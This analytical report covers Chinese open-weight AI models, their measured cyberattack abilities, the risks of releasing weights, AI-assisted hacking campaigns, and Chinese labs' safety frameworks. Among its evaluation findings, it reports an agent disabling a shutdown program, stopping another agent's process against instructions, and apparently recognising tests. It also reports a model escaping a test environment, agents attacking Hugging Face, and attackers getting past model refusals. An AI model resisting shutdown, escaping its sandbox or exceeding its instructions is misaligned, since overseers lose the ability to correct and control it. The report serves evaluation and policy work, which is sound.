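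These forecasts come from a pseudonymous blogger who had to estimate Mythos Preview's score, and a single strong release could overturn them. But they suggest that defenders may have more than five months before Chinese models match today's American ones, even if Chinese models now match American ones from five months ago. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* assumes the two periods are equal when it puts Chinese models six and a half months behind and concludes that whatever worries people about American AI today will come from China about six months later.

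### The gap in cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the severe risk with the best public measurements. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Of these, 18 suited a technically minded beginner, 25 someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task.

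On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack. In an exercise called "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

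UK AISI therefore estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Clark takes this to mean the gap is shrinking. He also thinks the weaker results on the long exercise fit a wider pattern in which open models look strong on narrow tests but do less well on tasks that combine many skills.

UK AISI is more cautious about the future. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before those jumps. UK AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

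The Chinese models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. The extra attempts make a model that succeeds occasionally much more useful, but they don't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

### Kimi K3 on the attack tests

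A week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and before it released the weights, the British and American governments' AI institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It found the model's cyber capabilities well behind those of the best American models and clearly ahead of GLM-5.2's.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
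|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Full code execution on ExploitBench | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete takeovers in "The Last Ones" | – | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The 76 percent comes from Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

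Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model is told where the flaw is and has to turn it into an attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches: crashing the program, reading and changing memory it should have no access to, taking control of what the program does next, and finally running any code it chooses on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 got partway with many of the flaws but never reached the final stage, while the strongest American models reached it for almost half of the flaws on average.

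This difference is more important than it looks from the scores. An attack that only crashes a browser is a nuisance, but one that runs the attacker's code can install spyware on the computer of anyone who opens a web page containing it. Kimi K3 did not manage the second kind of attack on this test, and that ability would make it most dangerous.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average across ten attempts on the simulated network. One attempt achieved a complete takeover, so the other nine averaged about step 15. If the true success rate were one in ten, an attacker who made 22 independent attempts would have about a 90 percent chance of at least one complete takeover. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could be below 1 percent or above 40 percent.

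Repeated attempts are also harder against real companies. The simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal that its designers built in. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it initial access and tells it to.

The two institutes stress that the results are preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the external safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer of OpenAI or Anthropic would get less help than the table suggests. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so the American models' advantage may be smaller for a criminal than it was in the tests.

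UK AISI planned to run its full set of tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public. By late November, it had not listed any results among its publications, nor any other evaluation of a Chinese model since July.

### Biology

There is no comparable public estimate for biological weapons. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, and CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro doesn't test dangerous biology. Its closest tests are two science benchmarks, on which V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 5 and 6 percentage points. One of them, FrontierScience, includes open-ended research problems in biology, physics and chemistry.

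A small gap between Chinese and American models on written questions is weak evidence of a small gap in dangerous ability. Someone trying to grow a virus needs help when an experiment fails, and giving that help is a different skill from answering written questions. In 2025 tests of open and closed models, those that did well on long biology questions were still far worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

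V4 Pro scored nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on written science questions but did much worse at hacking, which takes many steps and constant correction. If laboratory work resembles hacking in this respect, the gap in biology could be larger than the science scores suggest. This is a guess, and nobody has published the tests policymakers would need to judge how soon a Chinese model could help someone make a pathogen.

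### Whether the gap is widening

The evidence up to the middle of 2026 was mixed. CAISI's chart showed the American lead growing, while Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. Epoch found that open-weight models trailed by three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months in early 2026. UK AISI found that the gap in cyberattack capability had shrunk. In July, Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

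The autumn's results were less favourable to the Chinese companies. On 23 October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. It was also ahead of DeepSeek's updated V4.1-Flash. A month later it was 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so passing OpenAI's model had not closed the gap with American companies.

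The 18 points are not a clean measure of change, because Artificial Analysis had changed how it calculates the index and earlier scores are not directly comparable. EconoTimes gave a gap of only 11 to 12 points in early December, perhaps because it used an older American model. It also cited a "Progress Index" on which Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an earlier American model. EconoTimes names neither that model nor the index's publisher, so the 93-day figure is weak evidence that the gap is small.

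On the same index, Amazon reached the level of Claude Fable 5 after 177 days. If that is right, a large American company with no trouble buying chips was about six months behind Anthropic, roughly the same lag that most estimates give for the Chinese companies.

The timing of releases also affects the measured gap. Under Epoch's method, the gap grows by a day for every day without a better Chinese model and drops when one appears. Suppose a new Chinese flagship comes out every six months and cuts the gap to four months each time. The gap then grows to 10 months between releases and averages seven. If flagships came out every 12 months and still cut the gap to four, it would peak at 16 months and average 10. Estimates made just after a launch, like those for Kimi K3, measure the gap at its smallest.

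Chinese releases may be slowing. EconoTimes reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and that American limits on computing could lengthen the time between Moonshot's models from six months to twelve or more. If so, the gap with American models will probably widen in early 2027, although a strong model from either company could immediately reverse much of that.

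## How releasing model weights spreads risk across borders

UK AISI estimates a four-to-seven-month lag in cyber ability, which gives defenders some time to prepare. After that, the risk depends largely on whether the Chinese model that catches up is open or closed.

### What a developer gives up

Suppose a security researcher finds a gap in a model's safeguards that lets people get help with ransomware. The developer of a closed model can fix the gap for every user the same afternoon, then search its records for people who exploited it and ban them. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't install it on other people's machines. A hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' notes may eventually update it, but a ransomware gang will keep the old version.

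UK AISI considers this loss of control permanent. Refusal training is one of the few protections that come with the weights, and people who hold the weights can often undo it easily. According to *Beyond the Binary*, a company that trains a model further for its own purposes can also weaken the safeguards by accident and not notice, because standard tests often miss the change.

A licence that forbids harmful uses doesn't help much either. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence prohibited. In that case the weights went from the United States to China, and Meta had no practical way to enforce its terms.

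Companies that host large models still have some control over their use. Few people own the hardware to run a model the size of Kimi K3, so many use it through a cloud provider, which can filter requests and close accounts. But each provider decides how strict to be, and a well-funded attacker can rent or buy machines and run the model privately.

Open-weight models can also cause harm without a malicious user. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a UK AISI test environment in 2026, though it didn't try to break into other companies' websites. UK AISI regularly runs such tests and was monitoring the model. A small company that gives the same model access to its network may not monitor it, and Moonshot can't switch off that company's copy.

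### Added risk

The added risk, or marginal risk, of releasing a new model is the expected harm if the developer releases it minus the expected harm if the developer doesn't. The comparison has to include closed models, older open models and web search, because an attacker who couldn't get the new model would use one of those.

The table gives made-up numbers for a criminal with little skill who wants to break into a small company. The last column is the product of the two before it.

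| What the criminal uses | Chance of success if it helps | Chance that it helps | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and ordinary tools | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Older open model | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Existing closed model | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| New closed model | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| New open model | 15% | 100% | 15% |

Before either new model comes out, the criminal's best option is the older open model, which gives a 5 percent chance of success. The new closed model is by far the most capable, but its safeguards stop 19 of 20 attempts, so it doesn't improve this criminal's chances. The new open model is much weaker than the closed one, but it raises the criminal's chance of success by 10 percentage points, to 15 percent.

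The result depends heavily on how well the closed models' safeguards work. If the safeguards let through 30 percent of attempts, the existing closed model would give the criminal an 18 percent chance, and the new open model would add nothing. People who favour open release can therefore argue that closed models already give criminals so much help that another open model makes little difference. The case for restricting open models depends on closed models' safeguards working reasonably well in practice.

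Each release also raises the baseline for judging the next one. Once the 15 percent model is public, an open model that gives the criminal an 18 percent chance adds only three points. Two later models, at 21 and 24 percent, add three points each. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, yet together the three releases raise the criminal's chances from 15 to 24 percent. A developer that measures added risk only against the latest open model will miss this combined increase.

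The number of people who try to misuse a model also matters. A state intelligence service has skilled staff and its own tools, so an open model may save it time without giving it any new ability. The same model could let thousands of less skilled people attempt something they could not have done before.

### Refusals and risk scores

An open model can help with close to 100 percent of harmful requests. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in dual-use biology, which covers knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in how capable it was at such tasks.

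Refusing every such task would be wrong too, because a vaccine researcher or a company's security team may ask the same questions as an attacker. But a model that never refuses won't stop even a casual user who would give up after one refusal. Other testers also saw few refusals from Chinese open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of UK AISI's short hacking tasks, but too rarely to interfere with the tests. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist manipulative prompts.

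Concordia AI's platform scores the capability and safety of models from 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers separately. It covers four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The capability score rises when a model does well on tests of dangerous skills, and the safety score rises when it refuses harmful requests or resists attempts to manipulate it. Two models with the same capability score can therefore get very different risk ratings.

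The platform's first report covers the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest risk rating of any model had risen by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk. The risk ratings of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, while Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology. Models that reason step by step were far more capable than others but about equally safe, so their risk ratings were higher.

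Results on Concordia AI's biology tests were poor across the industry. Only 40 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of the requests in one set of harmful questions, and only 15 percent did so in a harder set. Four models beat human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. But other tests from 2025 found models far worse than experts at this kind of work, so relying on either result alone would be unwise.

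Concordia AI also found that open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones overall, except in biology, where they scored notably lower. Safety scores are less reassuring for open models, though, because someone who wants to misuse one can alter the published copy, while a closed model's score applies to what customers get as long as the developer keeps the safeguards in place. For an open model with dangerous abilities, the capability score is the better guide to the worst that users could do with it.

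### How long defenders had

Results from "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack described in the last section, give a rough estimate of how much time defenders had in 2026. UK AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Kimi K3, which finished the exercise once in ten attempts, launched 100 days later, on 16 July. Moonshot had promised to release its weights on 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic's announcement.

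Defenders had a little over three and a half months between the announcement of Mythos Preview, a closed model that could take over the whole simulated network, and the planned release of the weights of Kimi K3, which did so at least once. The few organisations with access to Mythos Preview could use that time to look for flaws in their own systems. Everyone else had to rely on those organisations, on software makers, or on closed models released in the following months. By the time UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, four generally available closed models had also taken over the whole network.

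The 111 days between the announcement and the release of the weights is a short time. Suppose a software maker learns of a flaw on the day of the announcement and needs 45 days to repair it, and a hospital takes another 60 days to test the update and install it on all its machines. The hospital is then protected six days before the release. If the software maker learns of the flaw two weeks after the announcement, the hospital finishes about a week after the release.

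One completed attack shows that a model has the necessary skills and can sometimes combine them, but not that an attacker can rely on it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, five steps fewer than Mythos Preview in its first test, so it was probably weaker, but the two models completed too few attacks to prove this. Even if they were equally likely to succeed, Kimi K3 would get one or none of their four successes in 20 attempts about 29 percent of the time. The difference between Kimi K3 and the best American model of July is much clearer. That model succeeded in seven of ten attempts, and if the two were equally likely to succeed, Kimi K3 would do this badly by comparison only about 1 percent of the time.

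Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 could keep track of an attack across several systems and recover when something failed. GLM-5.2 had often stopped after the early stages and had solved no challenges in the same suite. On a harder suite called FrontierCyber, Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed successes. Kimi K3 was thus a large step forward for open models but still unreliable at difficult attacks.

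The 111 days are best read as the time until an open-weight model first had some of this ability. Open models that match Mythos Preview overall would come later, and scaling01 forecasts them for March 2027. The weights are also of little use to attackers who can't afford to run them. As of August 2026, researchers at TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, had not recorded an attack using Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers.

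### Attacks with DeepSeek's models

TeamT5 found that hackers preferred DeepSeek. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that they liked its low price, weak safeguards and adaptability, even though other Chinese models were more powerful. TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs showing that groups affiliated with the Chinese government used DeepSeek throughout their operations. These groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work, although other factors may have contributed.

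The cost of the same hacking task can differ greatly between models. UK AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. A task cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In another pair, a task cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4 Pro, about 45 times less. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and the cost of running a downloaded copy can be quite different.

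In the best-known case, from October, the American security company CrowdStrike found that a hacking group with links to China had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, telecom companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names the group Vapor Panda and says it used DeepSeek along with another commercial model. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) adds that most of the work ran on DeepSeek.

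The group ran the models through a program called ARTEX, which gives a language model tools and splits an attack into tasks for several agents. A person chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions with instructions in Chinese. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said a human hacker typically issues up to 40 commands an hour and ARTEX could issue more than 1,500.

Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, put the number of compromised targets at 140, while CrowdStrike's own report confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the larger number also includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers had got in. Nine is therefore the safer figure, though 140 is a plausible estimate of the total.

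The case is good evidence that a Chinese model helped with attacks in many countries. It is weaker evidence about open weights, because it is unclear whether Vapor Panda ran a downloaded copy or sent its requests to DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek could have noticed the attacks and closed the accounts only if Vapor Panda used its servers, and in that case keeping the weights private would not have prevented the attacks.

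It is also unclear whether the group needed DeepSeek. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX can apparently also run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one break-in, the agents that planned the attack processed about 1.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. At the average cost per token in UK AISI's network exercise, that would be very roughly $17 with V4 Pro and $1,200 with Opus 4.5. A criminal working alone might care about the difference, but a group that spies on foreign ministries can probably afford either. For such a group, the stricter safeguards of American models are a more serious obstacle than the price.

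Those safeguards don't stop everyone. NDTV reports that a company selling hacking software used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, and that another group used Anthropic's Claude Code inside the systems of a Taiwanese technology company. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said hackers would like to use Western models but have to work much harder to get past the safeguards. The share of attempts that get help from a closed model, as used in the table above, is low but well above zero, and nobody has published a good estimate.

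People with fewer resources than a state group also use ARTEX. CrowdStrike attributes an earlier series of attacks on South Korean financial institutions to someone who was probably acting alone in China, and Google's threat researchers have seen extortion gangs use the program since late August. An individual or a gang is likely to gain more from AI than an intelligence service. But because ARTEX works with many models, these attacks are weak evidence of any one model's effect.

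ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition. Copies of DeepSeek's weights would probably also keep circulating if DeepSeek took them down.

### How many people use Chinese open models

Nobody can count the users of an open-weight model, because developers don't receive usage data from copies on private machines. The available figures measure popularity among programmers. By Trivium's count, about 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Chinese models, and Ding and Anderson note that Alibaba's Qwen has ranked among the world's most downloaded open-weight families.

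Neither figure measures how many people use the models. One download by a cloud provider can serve thousands of customers, while an automated system may download the same file every day for one team. The figures also combine models of very different sizes. *Beyond the Binary* found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. A small model that sorts customer emails raises a country's share of downloads but barely adds to severe risks. To assess those risks, it would be more useful to know how many people run the few largest models, and for what.

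### What open weights are good for

Most people who download these models have ordinary reasons, such as keeping confidential files in-house or building a product on a model that its developer can't change or withdraw. The low prices that attract hackers also help schools, start-ups and public services in poorer countries.

The economic benefits of releasing model weights are probably considerable but hard to measure. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 projection that open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to national economies in the long run, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence for open-weight AI.

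Some safety research also requires the weights. With them, a researcher can examine the calculations behind a model's answers, not just the answers, and test whether the model is hiding an ability. UK AISI does some of this work. Open models let universities do it too, without asking a developer for permission, and publish results the developer doesn't like.

Defenders also use open models. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate. An investigator has to give the model logs full of attack commands and possibly passwords. With an open model, the investigator can keep the logs in-house and avoid the risk that a provider's filter will mistake the investigation for an attack. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals, which SaferAI criticised, can be an advantage in this work.

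The attack on Hugging Face also shows that a closed model can harm outsiders. OpenAI had not released its agents' weights, yet the agents still reached another company's systems. But OpenAI was able to contain them once it discovered what they were doing.

Some of these benefits don't require the strongest model. A law firm or a school will often do well with an open model from a year ago, but an investigator may need a stronger one. *Beyond the Binary* therefore proposes tiered release, in which developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. A model with strong attack abilities could go to selected researchers and defenders first, and a weaker one to everyone.

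### The change in release practice

Chinese developers began to release some models more cautiously in the second half of 2026, with Z.ai the first clear example. On 14 August, it said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its protections, warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also told organisations about flaws in their systems before the release.

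*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and got selected security partners to evaluate it during the delay before release. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest attack abilities.

Two weeks is enough to repair some of the flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but it is much shorter than the 111 days in the earlier calculation. The model can presumably also find flaws in software that Z.ai never examined. The delay gave defenders time without reducing the model's abilities. But Z.ai acted two months before the government proposed its export ban, so fear of that ban can't explain the decision.

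In the autumn, other companies went further. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba kept the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max private. Ding and Anderson add that recent models from all three companies are also better at defence.

Removing an ability from an open-weight model is usually a stronger measure than training the model to refuse. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to, so someone who gets past the refusals could get more help from it than from a model that learned little about attacks. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, said that removing attack material from training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no method eliminates the risk.

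Developers can probably separate attack ability from defensive ability only partly, because both begin with finding a flaw. Turning the flaw into a working attack takes further skills, and developers may be able to leave out some of those without losing much defensive ability. Ding and Anderson cite no independent tests that show how much attack ability Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro lost, or how much defensive ability they kept.

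The companies' motives are also uncertain. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. Charles Li of TeamT5 thinks Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as strategic assets to keep at home. A company can also earn more from a strong model if customers have to pay to use it on the company's servers, which may be reason enough for Alibaba.

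A company that restricts its models because it fears misuse will keep doing so even if the government drops the export ban, while one that was only preparing for the ban may go back to releasing everything. In either case, the earlier weights stay in circulation, so a hacker who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro less helpful than Kimi K3 can keep using Kimi K3.

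## What Chinese companies do to manage severe risks

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and Tencent weakened Hy4 before releasing it. Each decision applied to one model, and either company can decide differently about its next. A safety framework commits a company before it knows what its next model can do. Chinese developers have made such promises since 2024, but for most of that time they published very little about how they kept them.

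### The promises of 2024

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to decide which levels of severe risk they would not accept and to explain how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. They were to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Chinese signatories, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai, did not. Z.ai still had no published framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

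DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent did not sign the Seoul commitments. But in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments from China's AI Industry Alliance, a body with close ties to the industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release, protect their data and computer systems, and be open about what their models can and can't do. A month later, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared these promises with Western ones and saw them converging.

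The resemblance is mostly in the list of activities. The Alliance's signatories did not promise to set thresholds or to stop at any particular point. A company could find in testing that a model was very good at planning cyberattacks, report this, and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments.

Even this milder promise was hard to check, as DeepSeek's silence about testing V3.2 showed a year later. According to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, published in September 2025, Chinese companies, unlike American ones, don't announce the results of their tests for severe risks. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, link the silence to the Chinese authorities' cautious approach. If a company publishes evidence that its model can help someone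 make a poison, its regulator learns of this too and can delay the launch.

### Yellow and red lines

The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 has the thresholds that the Alliance's pledge lacks. For each risk, a yellow line and a red line divide models into three zones. A developer can release a model in the green zone as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger protections and tighter control over who uses the model. In the red zone, the developer suspends development or release.

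In biology, for example, a model might cross the yellow line when it can find mistakes in laboratory protocols as well as a trained technician does, and the red line when it can guide an amateur through growing a dangerous virus. The lines mark absolute levels of ability, so a model that crosses the red line is in the red zone even if other models crossed it earlier.

Shanghai AI Lab applied the framework to existing models in the same month. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that the researchers could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and that they would need a detailed threat analysis and more thorough tests to draw a stronger conclusion.

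This result was awkward for companies that publish weights, because a developer can't control who uses a model once anyone can download it. Read strictly, the framework would have required developers of open models in the yellow zone to keep the weights private. But the laboratory has no authority over DeepSeek or Alibaba, and both kept releasing open models.

### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies on safety since 2024. Its Summer 2026 grades cover nine companies, three of them Chinese. FLI collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey it sent to the companies, stopping on 3 June 2026. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, then graded each company in six areas. They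 used absolute standards and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. FLI averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic (highest) | Mistral (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D− (0.88) | D− (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) | F (0.33) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | F |
| Current harms | C− | C− | D− | B− | F |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | F | B− | F |
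| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D− | F | B | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D− | B+ | D− |

The Chinese companies did best on current harms, an area that includes safety benchmarks, user privacy and the marking of AI-generated content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C there, and Z.ai and Alibaba were not far behind. All three Chinese companies failed in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders can check them. This fits Chinese law, whose binding duties mostly concern content and procedure.

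The reviewers wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect regulation in China rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. They said a company that leaves the control of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance shows "complete passivity". But they credited Z.ai with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents, and Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

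Nationality explains only part of the ranking. Elon Musk's xAI scored 0.65, below Z.ai and Alibaba, and Mistral, a French company, came last. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai had fallen from D to D− and DeepSeek from D to F since the previous edition, in the winter of 2025, while Alibaba stayed at D−.

The grades measure what a company discloses at least as much as what it does. Z.ai answered FLI's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and tests that DeepSeek ran in private could hardly improve its grades. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered that survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that FLI had organised. A company could manage its risks well and still decline to sign. These two indicators can't account for three failing grades in risk assessment, though. FLI did not grade Moonshot, Tencent or MiniMax, and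 its evidence ends before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, used a much simpler measure in October 2026. It looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released in recent years and found published safety test results for 3.6 percent of them (about 31 models), according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news report.

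The 3.6 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as a model. The nine companies released about 95 models each, a number that almost certainly includes many small versions and specialised variants. A tiny model that captions videos doesn't need a bioweapons test. Suppose companies publish tests for at most the strongest model in each family. If each family had ten models, covering every family would give a share of 10 percent, so 3.6 percent would mean that almost two thirds of families had no published tests. If families averaged 28 models, 3.6 percent would be enough to cover the strongest model in each. The share of flagship models with published tests for severe risks would be a better guide to how careful these companies are, and it would also exclude older models that were too weak to be dangerous.

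SemiAnalysis's figure is still evidence that Chinese companies do not generally publish safety results. It also fits what the South China Morning Post reported a year earlier.

### Independent tests of DeepSeek's models

Outsiders can test a model even when its developer publishes nothing. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's updated V4.1-Flash in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes the evaluations as an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group.

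The evaluations tested whether agents running on the model would exceed their instructions, evade human oversight or manipulate people. In one experiment, an agent working on a task received a warning that a program was about to shut it down. It disabled the program in 39 percent of the tests. The figure fell to 2 percent when the agent had explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. In a longer task, the agent freed up memory by stopping a second agent's program, which it had been instructed to leave alone.

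Adding one sentence removed most of the problem in the shutdown test. Operators who know about the problem can add that sentence, but the many people who build products on V4.1-Flash may not know about it. Fangcun also found that the new version behaved better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one on blackmail. It cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it could behave worse in ordinary use.

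Fangcun tested DeepSeek's model through the public interface, without money or special access from the company. That makes its findings more credible, but it also means Fangcun could test the model only after DeepSeek released it.

DeepSeek itself asked Concordia AI to assess another model, V4-Pro-0813. Concordia AI published the results on 25 November, as 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. If "0813" stands for 13 August, the results came out more than three months after that version. DeepSeek had been sending V4-Pro's traffic to V4.1-Flash since September. DeepSeek had previously kept its tests to itself, so an outside assessment is a real change, but this one appeared too late to tell users much before they adopted the model. For an assessment to affect a release, the assessor would need access beforehand and the company would need a rule for acting on the results.

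### DeepSeek's levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risks" in the transparency section of its website. The term here means much the same as severe risks. The summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

For each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and places it in one of three levels. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describe the conditions for publishing the weights.

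| Level | The model's ability in the area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | An analysis of the red lines, strict protections and approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a release in stages |
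| L3 | At or above the frontier | The same analysis and approval, plus a documented margin of safety |

A red line in this policy is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. The company estimates the risk remaining after its protections and compares it with the red line. At L3, it may publish the weights only if the remaining risk is far enough below the line, and it must record this in writing. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead, and it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

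DeepSeek assigns levels by area, so the same model can be at L1 for biology and L3 for cyberattacks. The cyberattack level alone can be enough reason to keep the model's weights private, even if the model is mediocre in general rankings. Assigning levels by area is sensible, given how unevenly V4 Pro did in CAISI's tests.

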